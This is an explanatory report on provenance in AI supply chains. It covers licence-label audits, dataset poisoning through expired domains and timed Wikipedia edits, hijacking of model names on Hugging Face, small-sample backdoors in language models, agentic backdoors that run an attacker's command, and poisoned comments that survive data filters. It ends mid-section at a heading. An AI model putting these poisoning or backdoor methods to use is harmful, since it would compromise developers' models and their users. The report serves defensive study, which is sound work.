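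Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 were false. It accepted 10 of the false messages, rejected 626 and let 76 through marked as containing something unproven. All 10 mistakes involved stale evidence, in which the sender cited a software test that had passed but failed after someone changed the code. These are good results, but Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, and the test assumes that the logging service is honest, even though whoever runs it now has the power to misreport that the sender used to have.

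### When nearly everything is unverified

If most claims are marked "unverified", people will probably stop noticing the mark. So few models on Hugging Face declare a training dataset that an accurate display would show "unknown" beside the training data of almost every model on the site. By Ghosh's figures, if receivers ignored the "unproven" mark and acted on those messages anyway, they would accept 86 false messages instead of 10, or 12% of the total.

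A strict standard can leave many claims marked unverifiable even when there is something to check them against. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), researchers evaluated an agent that helps maintain documentation. They split its answers into separate factual claims and, across 192 pairs of answers, compared each claim with a person's answer to the same question. A claim counted as correct only if the person's answer addressed it and agreed. If the person hadn't mentioned the point, the claim counted as unverifiable. Many of the people's answers were short, so a large share of the claims were unverifiable.

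Those claims weren't necessarily doubtful, so one way to reduce label fatigue may be to use separate labels for "nobody has looked", "someone looked and couldn't tell" and "someone found a contradiction". Each calls for a different reaction, and people learn to ignore a single label that covers all three. Software can also act on most labels without showing them to anyone. A company could set its systems to keep images with unchecked licences out of commercial products, and alert a person only when someone tries to use one.

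The other worry is that work will stop while everyone waits for checks. Ghosh allows for this, as do Li and Xia. Ghosh gives the example of an agent that requests a $120 refund and makes three claims: that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on the order, that the refund software passed its tests, and that the agent fetched the order from the company's server. If the log proves Alice's approval, the receiver could pay and treat the other two claims as unverified statements from the sender. Li and Xia want organisations to agree in advance whether to respond to a gap in verification by refusing the request, quarantining it as Tan and colleagues' gate does, continuing for a limited time with restrictions, or asking a person.

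Whether to check a claim before acting on it depends mostly on what a mistake would cost. Suppose an unchecked claim has a 10% chance of being wrong and a check costs $20. If acting on a wrong claim would cost $50, the expected loss is $5, so it makes sense to skip the check. If it would cost $5,000, the expected loss is $500, so the check is worth paying for. This calculation requires a realistic error rate for that kind of claim, which few organisations are likely to have.

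## Whether licence labels on datasets and models can be relied on

Licence labels are among the few claims about training data whose errors researchers have tried to count. A licence is a copyright owner's permission to use a work on stated terms, and hosting sites display it as a short label such as "MIT". Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 allow almost any use, but anyone who passes the work on must include the licence text and copyright notice. Non-commercial licences rule out business use. Share-alike licences require people who adapt the work to release the result on the same terms.

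The four views imply different things about these labels. If owners usually apply the right label and later copying corrupts it, signing the original label and keeping it with each copy would fix most of the problem. If many labels are wrong from the start because the uploader didn't own the work, signing them preserves the error, so someone has to check the uploader before the label is signed. Proofs would help little, since no calculation can show whether an owner consented. People who want a verification status on every claim expect a mix of correct and incorrect labels that look alike.

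### The 2023 audit

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections that developers use for fine-tuning. For each dataset, annotators gathered the licences reported on GitHub, Hugging Face, Papers with Code (a site that links research papers to data and code) and elsewhere. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself, not the accompanying code. If they found several, they classed the dataset by the strictest.

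The three sites listed no licence for 69–72% of the datasets. The annotators reduced that share to about 30%. The audit reported error rates above 50%, but these rates count a missing label as an error. On Hugging Face, the site's licence category matched the annotators' for only 35% of datasets, but in about three-quarters of the mismatches the annotators had found a licence where the site had no label.

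A developer who sees a label allowing commercial use wants to know how often such labels are right. The audit's counts give an answer:

| Site | Datasets labelled for commercial use | Annotators agreed | Annotators found no licence for the data | Annotators found a non-commercial or academic-only licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 519 | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| Hugging Face | 462 | 38% | 35% | 26% |
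| Papers with Code | 351 | 89% | 9% | 2% |

About a quarter of the audited licence labels on Hugging Face contradicted the dataset authors' own terms. Mahari and colleagues think this usually happened because contributors mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. Some of the contradictions are debatable, because the audit treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. Those terms forbid using OpenAI's outputs to develop competing models, but they may not bind someone who only downloads a dataset that another person generated.

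The audit also took the authors' statements as correct. If a dataset's authors had copied novels without permission and declared an MIT licence, the audit would have counted a site that displayed "MIT" as accurate. It therefore measured how well sites repeated the authors' labels, and it can't show how often the authors had the right to grant those licences.

Mahari and colleagues published their corrected labels in a searchable tool, with links to the licences, and later projects have used the labels. Licence labelling on the hosting sites still has large gaps. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 74.7% of all datasets on Hugging Face had no recognisable licence tag. The 2025 study covered far more datasets than the 2023 audit, so it doesn't show that labelling got worse, but publishing corrections in a separate database hasn't filled the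 gaps on the hosting sites.

### Labels without the licence text

Jewitt's group, at Queen's University in Canada, published an earlier audit in February 2026. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* asked whether artefacts with permissive labels include the documents that those licences require. The researchers first had to work out which datasets, models and applications belonged together:

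1. They took all the models on Hugging Face in August 2025, kept those with at least one "like" and added the models from which these descended.
2. They kept a model only if its publisher, or the publisher of one of its ancestors, had named a training dataset in the model's metadata.
3. They searched GitHub for Python programs that mention one of the models, analysed the code to confirm that it loads the model, and dropped projects that no user had starred.

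This produced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of them, all three had an MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label. A scanner then looked for a copyright notice and at least 90% of the licence text in the files most likely to contain licence information.

| Permissively labelled artefacts | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
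|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Large organisations did no better. Only 7 of 462 artefacts from the 15 most-followed publishers had both documents. Faulty scanning can't explain much of this. When the researchers checked their method against full scans of 1,089 repositories, it had missed the licence entirely in 1.4% of datasets and 2.2% of models. The design of the sites is a more likely cause. GitHub developers routinely add a licence file, whereas Hugging Face publishers usually enter the licence as metadata on the dataset's or model's card.

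The researchers also checked whether the copyright notice reached the next stage from the few datasets and models that had both documents. It did in 16 of 58 links from these datasets to models (27.59%) and in 121 of 2,104 links from these models to applications (5.75%).

The first percentage is reported to two decimal places but is much less precise than that. If the 58 links were independent and chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 40%. The real uncertainty is greater because the links start from at most 23 datasets, and one publisher may be responsible for several of them.

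The second uses a larger sample but is harder to interpret. A program that loads a model by name usually doesn't contain a copy of it, because the user's computer downloads the model from Hugging Face. The program's developer may therefore not be redistributing anything that requires the notice. The matching also ignored only differences in punctuation, spacing and capital letters, so a reworded credit counted as lost.

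All the chains depend on what publishers chose to declare, so a publisher who hides a source can't appear in the results. Few models have a declared training dataset, and the audit didn't check those declarations against the data the models were trained on. Publishers who disclose their data may be more careful about licences than the rest, in which case the true picture is worse, but the bias could run the other way.

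### A missing text and a false label

Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a dataset of human preferences between AI answers, has an MIT label but doesn't include the MIT licence text. Anthropic released the dataset itself and presumably intended the MIT licence to apply. It could supply the missing text by adding a file. A dataset of stolen books with a false MIT label would pass the February audit if it included the full licence text and an invented copyright line.

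The 96.5% figure shows that users can rarely meet the licence's conditions by copying what they received, but it doesn't measure the share of labels that are false. A campaign to add the missing files would help honest publishers and their users, but it would also make false labels more convincing.

The group's July 2026 study comes closer to measuring false labels. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains and recorded whether the type of licence changed. Some 62.3% of the chains included an artefact with no declared licence. In 88.8% of the chains where the dataset had no declared licence, the model still had a definite one. Among chains with a licence at every stage, 37.5% lost at least one type of licence. Share-alike terms reached the application in 739 of 15,678 chains (4.7%), compared with 95.1% for permissive terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues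 had already reported that 35.5% of transitions from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

Some of the contrast between permissive and share-alike terms is coincidence. Developers often choose a permissive licence for their own work regardless of the licences upstream, and the study counts this as survival if the dataset was permissive too. Popular models also have a large effect on the totals. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 21 declared training datasets, and 1,656 applications use it. If every combination of dataset and application forms a chain, this model accounts for nearly 35,000 chains, or 15% of the total.

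A changed licence label isn't always false. A model's licence sets out what its developer permits, and it is not settled in law whether a model is an adaptation of its training data. The case for inherited terms seems stronger when one model is adapted from another, because the adapted model usually contains an altered version of its parent's weights. Laufer and colleagues found that licences drift between models too, often away from company licences such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama.

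The most heavily used tenth of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model gained a licence that its dataset lacked. Settling the licence status of a few popular datasets, such as the image collection ImageNet-1K, would therefore resolve much of the uncertainty.

### Tracing a label back through its sources

A dataset's publisher may own the new material in it but not the older datasets used to make it. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a program built at LG AI Research to find such problems. The program searches the web for a dataset's licence and its sources, including any software and AI models used to make the data, then does the same for each source until none are left. It scores the dataset and each source on 18 legal criteria, then gives the dataset the lowest of these scores on each criterion.

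The program started from 3,612 datasets, mostly the most-downloaded ones on Hugging Face, and reached 17,429 items, in one case by following 16 levels of sources. There were 2,852 datasets whose own terms allowed commercial use, but after tracing their sources, the program judged only 605 of them (21%) safe to use commercially.

The other 79% didn't necessarily have false labels, because under the lowest-score rule, one restrictive source can disqualify a dataset with dozens of unproblematic ones. The program also found no licence terms for more than half of the 17,429 items, so uncertainty was common. The scores are the company's own assessments of risk, and no court has tested them. LG AI Research's *About NEXUS*, which describes the public database of results, says that lawyers also check the findings and that the company can't guarantee their accuracy.

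Tests of the program suggest that tracing is at least affordable. Five lawyers pooled their work on 216 datasets to agree on reference answers. The program's lists of sources overlapped with those answers by 81%, compared with 64% for lawyers working separately. It took 53 seconds and cost 29 cents per dataset, against about 40 minutes and $207 for a lawyer. At those rates, examining 17,429 items would cost about $5,000 with the program and $3.6 million with lawyers. But if the program misses one source, it also misses everything behind that source, so errors are likely to increase the further back it traces.

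Even perfect tracing stops at whatever the first publisher wrote, whether or not that publisher had the right to grant the licence.

### Choosing sources whose owners set the licence

When Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled *The Common Pile v0.1*, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, they accepted a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information. They wanted to avoid "license laundering", their term for redistributing a copyrighted work, usually someone else's, under an incorrect licence. They therefore excluded an existing collection of YouTube transcripts, a dataset of posts from the discussion site Hacker News, and OpenAlex, a research paper catalogue with known licensing errors.

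YouTube lets uploaders choose an open licence, and some apply it to other people's videos. Kandpal and colleagues hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that consistently published original, openly licensed material, then collected more than 1.1 million videos from them. This issuer-first approach required one decision for roughly every 550 videos, which was far less work than investigating each video.

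They were stricter with ordinary web pages. Software searched for Creative Commons licence markers, and people then checked the 1,000 sites with the most text and kept 537. A marker on a page may apply only to a photograph, leaving the article around it under ordinary copyright. They also removed wikis that were mostly song lyrics or transcripts, whatever licence the wiki displayed.

A licence label on a whole collection may not apply to the items in it. FineWeb, a widely used collection of web text, is accurately labelled with an open licence called ODC-By, but that licence covers only the compilation. A developer who applies it to the individual documents will be wrong.

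Kandpal and colleagues found no reliable way to automate these judgements. Software often misses a licence shown as an image, and people write contradictory statements such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY". The team could not check everything by hand either, so for source code and many research papers they relied on licence data that others had collected. They acknowledge that some wrongly licensed text probably got through and that owners may have changed their terms since late 2024.

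The strict rules still left enough text to train two seven-billion-parameter models that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size. The Llama models date from 2023, so the result doesn't show that a developer could train one of today's leading models this way.

### One dataset from a pirate library to an application

Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books, shows how little each later party could learn from the label:

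1. **Copying.** The books came from Bibliotik, a pirate library. Whoever packaged them could have stopped there, because the source gave no reason to think the authors had agreed.
2. **Relabelling.** The dataset circulated under an MIT label, although no rights holder had granted that licence. A host could have asked for evidence of permission or opened ten of the books and read their copyright pages.
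3. **Merging.** A larger text collection called the Pile included Books3. Its compilers could have left the books out until somebody confirmed the rights.
4. **Training.** Jewitt and colleagues name Anthropic's Claude, Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT among the models trained on Books3. Developers who had the text could have compared its titles with publishers' catalogues.
5. **Release.** The models came with their own terms, which gave no sign of the unresolved rights. An application developer could ask for a list of the training data but had no books to inspect.

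Signing the MIT label in the second step would have identified someone to question, but the label would still have been false. The easiest effective check was to inspect the books before they spread. The Danish Rights Alliance forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023, after developers had already trained models on it.

### When a missing licence may not matter

Defenders of the present system have a good argument that these audits expect too much paperwork from owners who label their own work. If a company selects "MIT" for a dataset it made, everyone understands what that means, and the company seems unlikely to sue users because it forgot to attach the licence text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* concedes that it measured how artefacts appear to users and didn't establish what their publishers intended. The argument doesn't apply to a stranger's upload, but it is the strongest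 one for signing, because a signature could show that the label came from the company's account.

Training may also be lawful without any licence. US law allows some unlicensed copying as fair use, but the defendant must raise the defence and courts decide each case on its facts. The court in *Kadrey v. Meta* granted Meta partial summary judgment on fair use, but the court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* rejected the defence where the new product arguably competed with the source. The EU has a copyright exception for data mining that requires lawful access to the material, among other conditions.

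How a developer got its copies can matter even when the training is lawful. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which the court approved in July 2026.

Mahari and colleagues expect fair use to be a weaker defence for datasets created specifically to train models. For example, the makers of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, paid workers to write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Fair use depends partly on whether the new use serves a different purpose from the original, and training models is what SQuAD was made for. Developers therefore have more reason to follow the licence on such a dataset. Even if training needs no permission, licence terms still apply to anyone who redistributes a dataset or model.

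### What would settle the question

None of these audits checked with a large sample of rights holders whether they had agreed to the labels on their work. A better test would use a random sample of labels, grouped by who applied them: the creator of the material, someone who combined it with other people's work, or someone who uploaded it again. Two teams would investigate each label separately, contacting the owners where possible. They would record whether the label was correct and included the licence text, correct but missing the text, contrary to the owner's terms, or impossible to resolve. About 400 labels in each group would give estimates within roughly five percentage points. The sample would also need to include models with undisclosed training data, and only their developers could supply that data.

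If nearly all the creators' labels were right and many of the re-uploaders' were wrong, it would make sense to sign the creators' labels now and re-examine the re-uploaders'. If creators also made frequent mistakes, such as putting a code licence on data they had collected from others, signing their labels before checking them would mostly preserve those mistakes. If a large share of labels could not be resolved, it would make more sense to attach a status to each label.

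## Whether training data comes from where its records say

A dataset's entry for a photograph might give a caption, a date and the web address where a crawler found the image. Even if all three are accurate, a developer who downloads the file from that address two years later can get a different picture.

Developers who don't check whether training data comes from its recorded source can argue that a wrong record hardly matters. They filter and deduplicate data before training, then train the model further on carefully chosen examples, and any of these steps might remove the harm. If so, checking each source at collection is mostly wasted effort.

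All four views assume that training data does not come from where its records say. People who favour signing would record a hash of every file when they collect it. People who want to check issuers first would find out who controls a website, or whether a worker who claims to be a doctor is one. A proof of training could confirm that a developer used a particular file, but not where the file came from. A verification status would show when somebody last compared a file with its source.

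### An address that changes hands

Many large image datasets are only lists. LAION-5B, for example, contains only addresses and captions, and the images themselves, several hundred terabytes of them, stay on other people's websites. Everyone who uses such a dataset has to download the images again. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this:

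1. The dataset's maintainer records an image's address and caption.
2. The website's owner stops paying for the domain name, and the registration expires.
3. An attacker buys the name and puts a different image at the same address.
4. The next person to download the dataset gets the attacker's image with the original caption.

To see how many images were exposed, they looked up the domains in ten datasets in 2022 and checked which expired ones were for sale:

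| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

At 2023 prices, someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Older datasets were generally more vulnerable, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already expired.

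Carlini and colleagues bought six domains that had hosted images listed in each dataset and counted the people who tried to download them. They returned only error messages, but they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images (0.00025%) without changing any captions, then trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases.

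The attack was cheap and feasible in 2023, but they searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried it out and found none. The closest case was a domain whose new owner served advertisements in place of the pictures.

### What a content hash catches

Recording a hash of each image at collection would defeat this attack, because the download program could then discard any file whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers added SHA-256 image hashes to six datasets: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

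Download scripts don't always check a dataset's published hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub, two datasets of faces, had hashes before Carlini and colleagues' study, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still had no hashes when Carlini and colleagues revised it.

One reason to leave the hash check off is that it rejects a lot of harmless data. Websites routinely resize and recompress pictures, which changes their hashes. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, nearly all presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays much the same when a picture is resized, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a harmful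 image that passes it.

A hash can reveal that an image has changed only if it was computed from the image itself, before the change. LAION-5B originally came with hashes of the addresses and captions, which did not protect the images. A maintainer who adds hashes years after collection can record only what each address holds at that point. If a domain has already changed hands, the check will accept the new owner's image and reject the original.

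### An official snapshot with a temporary edit

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live site, so developers train on snapshots that it publishes regularly. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. An attacker who knows when an article will be copied can make a false edit just before then. Even if volunteers remove the edit an hour later, it will still be in the snapshot.

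Carlini and colleagues could estimate when Wikipedia would copy most articles to within about 30 minutes, because it copied them in a fixed order and published live statistics on its progress. They also found that about 32% of reversions in 18 months of past edits took more than an hour. From these findings, they estimated that an attacker could get false text into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

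Hashing the snapshot wouldn't expose the false edit, because the edit is part of the official file. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections from that day. Editors have reversed about half of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would leave about a fifth as much of it in the snapshot. Neither measure stops a subtle falsehood that no editor notices. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness.

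### A model name with a new owner

The model behind a familiar name can also change. Hugging Face identifies each model by its publisher and title, as in "AIOrg/Translator_v1", and programs often download a model by that name alone. When a publisher deletes its account, an attacker can register the publisher's name and upload a different model under the same title. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), who work at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describe this attack in *Model Namespace Reuse*.

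If a publisher deletes its account, programs that use its model stop working, which warns their developers. It is more dangerous when a publisher moves its models to a new account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working and their developers have no reason to update the name. If an attacker then registers the old account and uploads a model with the same name, the redirect ends and the programs start downloading the attacker's model.

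Saraf and Balassiano tried this on models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry offered to their customers. They registered abandoned names and uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own computers. When they deployed the models through each service, the code ran and gave them access to the machines hosting the models. Vertex AI's listing had a green tick for models that Google had verified as deployable. Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

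Since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for orphaned models and blocked their deployment. Developers can protect themselves by keeping their own copy of a model or by requesting an exact version, identified by a hash. An attacker's copy wouldn't contain that version, so the download should fail. Saraf and Balassiano said the underlying risk remained for anyone who downloads models by name alone.

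### Claims about who wrote the data

Some datasets are valuable mainly because of who wrote them, which a hash cannot verify. For example, a developer may pay for answers written by people, medical advice written by doctors, or text in a language with few speakers.

Suppose a developer pays crowd workers by the task to summarise articles, and some of them submit summaries written by a chatbot. The supplier records these summaries as human work, perhaps in good faith. A model trained on them then learns the chatbot's habits and mistakes from data labelled as human judgement. Having a second worker check the summaries adds little if both workers use the same chatbot.

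False expertise is harder to detect from the text, because a chatbot can write a confident medical answer for someone who knows no medicine. A labelling company can check applicants against a register of doctors. That would catch an invented name, but a real doctor could pass the check and then let someone else use the account. The company would also need to check the work itself, for example by briefly interviewing the worker about a few answers chosen at random.

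Training data records can mislead developers about who wrote a text even when no one has lied. If a volunteer fills a small-language Wikipedia with machine translations, the web address, licence and snapshot in the record can all still be correct. A developer who trains on that edition will probably assume that it shows how speakers of the language write. A translation program that learns from the same pages may repeat their errors in the next batch of articles.

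Small languages are especially exposed because they have fewer alternative sources of text. Carlini and colleagues note that multilingual datasets often rely on Wikipedia more heavily than English datasets do, and that one well-known model, multilingual BERT, was trained entirely on the 104 largest editions. Of the 35 non-English editions they examined, 22 were easier than the English one to poison by getting deliberate false edits into snapshots, and the estimated share of vulnerable articles reached 25.3% in the worst case.

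Automatic screening of contributed data has done badly in at least one test. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes mixing 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset, then running several anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best scored 0.378 on a scale where 1 means finding them all with no false alarms, and still missed more than half. These were deliberate attacks, and text a worker copied from a chatbot might be easier or harder to spot.

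### How little poisoned text it takes

A few hundred false records among billions can matter, because a model doesn't learn only from what is common in its data. Researchers used to describe the danger as a percentage of the training set. This made the largest models look fairly safe, since poisoning 0.1% of a large training set could mean writing more than 100,000 documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. This was meant to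 create a back door that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They repeated each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create a back door, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned text was 0.00016% of the total. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data, and further experiments supported this. When the team fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

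Souly and colleagues had the back door produce gibberish, a harmless behaviour, partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, says the finding applies to simple back doors with low-stakes effects. More complex behaviour may need more documents. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and the team didn't test whether the back door would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a back door that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

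The study also assumed that the documents would reach the training data. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that a real attacker must first get them into the data, and that the effect must then survive the defences that come after training. More recent experiments have tested both steps.

### Whether filtering removes the poison

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. A comment makes the origin record misleading in a new way, since the record can correctly name a newspaper's page while a stranger wrote part of the text. They simulated the comments on saved copies of real pages and put them through the published filters for Dolma 3, an open training dataset:

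| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The last three filters remove about 94% of the comments that reach them, but they discard most pages of this kind whatever the comments contain. Pages with their original, innocent comments passed only slightly more often, 7.2% of the time compared with 5.5%. Removing duplicate documents did not affect survival rates.

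An attacker can make up for such losses by posting more. At 0.13%, getting 250 poisoned pages into the dataset would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker could skip them, and by the same figures about 6,300 successful posts would be enough. Some sites require a login or have moderators, which would raise the number.

It isn't clear that 250 comments would have the same effect as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, because the comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues tested only one filtering system and posted nothing on live websites, so commercial developers' results could differ in either direction.

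Other filters don't seem much better at recognising poison. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a test of a widely used quality classifier on text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately poisoned material. The classifier rated 42.6% of it good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. For three sets of poisoned data from earlier research, the share that passed filtering was within 6.4 percentage points of the share for matching clean data. Developers designed these filters to find well-written text, which can still be poisoned.

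Developers increasingly clean training data by having a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that this eliminated crude poisoning attacks, including strings meant to make a model produce nonsense, the type of attack used in the 250-document study. But about two-thirds of false claims written as ordinary prose survived with their meaning intact.

### Whether later training removes it

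Graf and colleagues also tested the effect on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters by adding training text that praised one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model favored the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary instruction training then removed most of the bias, leaving the poisoned model at 54.0% and the clean one at 51.3%. It removed the bias more completely in the larger models than in the smallest.

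Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite pattern. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used three stages of clean training to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoned text was meant to create a back door that made the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a trigger that could occur naturally on the target's computers, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the back door.

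Graf and colleagues planted a general preference for one car maker, which can affect many ordinary answers, and further training on ordinary answers may well dilute it. Hu and colleagues planted a rule about one unusual situation. The rule has no effect until that situation arises, so clean training may never affect it. The wording of the poison also mattered. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, documents that stated the rule as a fact worked far better than imitation conversations, which got only 3.2% with the same trigger and model size. Graf and colleagues used questions and answers, which are closer to the weaker method.

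*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a result that fits this explanation. A back door planted during fine-tuning made models comply with harmful requests, and later clean training on preferences about harmful requests switched it off. That training directly addressed the behaviour the back door had changed, whereas Hu and colleagues' clean stages did nothing to train the agent out of its rule.

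However, Hu and colleagues' main result used a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which would require an attacker to supply about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' study. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison got 0.8%, so chance clearly played a part. Together these studies show that a small number of documents can plant a back door and that a back door can survive later training, but they don't yet show that 250 documents can plant one that survives.

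On this evidence, filtering and later training are poor substitutes for checking sources when the poison is deliberate and well written, though they work better against crude text and mild biases. But no developer can investigate every page on the web. Graf and colleagues suggest easier measures, such as separating comments from the main article and flagging pages where anyone can post without an account. Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of training data as part of an agent's security, but they consider it more practical to screen an agent's commands before they run, since nobody can guarantee clean data.

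### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would compare the two approaches on the same data. Researchers would plant harmless markers in a private copy of a web crawl by each of the routes above, including changed addresses, temporary edits and strangers' comments. One team would filter the data as developers do now, while another would also check its origins by comparing hashes, looking up changes of domain ownership and separating out comments. Both teams would then run all the usual later training and test for the markers.

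The test should include 250, 2,500 and 25,000 poisoned documents, several runs of each and some models larger than 13 billion parameters. It would also need many test requests, because a model that showed no marker in 1,000 attempts could still have a true rate as high as about 0.3%. If the filtered models showed markers no more often than the origin-checked ones, developers could reasonably check only the riskiest sources. If the markers survived only in the filtered models, checking at collection would be worthwhile even if it were expensive and lost some good data.

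Two parts of the question can be answered without training a model. Anyone could repeat the 2022 survey of expired domains on current datasets and find out how many downloaders check hashes. To check authorship, a buyer could interview a random sample of the experts behind a dataset, or pay fluent speakers to read 100 random articles from a small-language Wikipedia. If they judged 30 of the 100 to be machine translations, the true share would probably be between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to decide whether to train on that edition.

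## Whether a valid signature shows that an artefact is sound

Even when every input's recorded origin is correct, something can go wrong while software turns the inputs into a finished program, dataset or model. Build provenance documents this step in a signed record of which system built the artefact, from which source and by which process. People disagree about whether such records lower the risk of harm or mainly lend authority to whatever passes through an approved pipeline.

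People who want every step signed expect provenance to keep out impostors and leave attackers fewer routes. On the issuer-first view, the build system is an issuer like any other, and someone should examine it before anyone relies on its records. People who prefer proofs would have a second party repeat the build and compare the results. Those who want a status on every claim would record who had examined the build system and when. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software, where build provenance is much more common than for models.

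### Two levels of build provenance

SLSA grades builds from level 0, which requires nothing, to level 3. At level 1 a record exists but is trivial to forge.

At level 2, a hosted platform such as GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for building and testing software, runs the build, then makes and signs the record. This protects against tampering after the build. Someone who steals a developer's publishing password can upload a malicious file, but can't easily get a signed record showing that the project's own build produced it.

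Level 2 gives much less protection while the build is running. The project decides what its build does, and a typical build runs code from many outside packages. If one of them is malicious, it may be able to reach the identity that signs the record, or leave something behind that affects the next build. Level 3 requires the platform to prevent both. The build's own steps must have no access to the signing secrets, and each build must start in a fresh environment. One build must also be unable to plant false files in a cache that another build uses. (A cache keeps downloaded or half-finished files so that later builds run faster.)

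*From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of slides from the software security group OWASP, gives a practical test for level 3. A platform fails if an attacker who has completely taken over a build job can still produce a trusted attestation.

According to SLSA's specification, level 3 only ensures "that a well-intentioned build runs securely", so a company that deliberately builds spyware can get a level 3 record for it. The level also applies to a single build and doesn't cover the packages that went into it. SLSA chose this so that a project wouldn't have to wait for everything upstream to reach the same level first.

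### The TanStack attack

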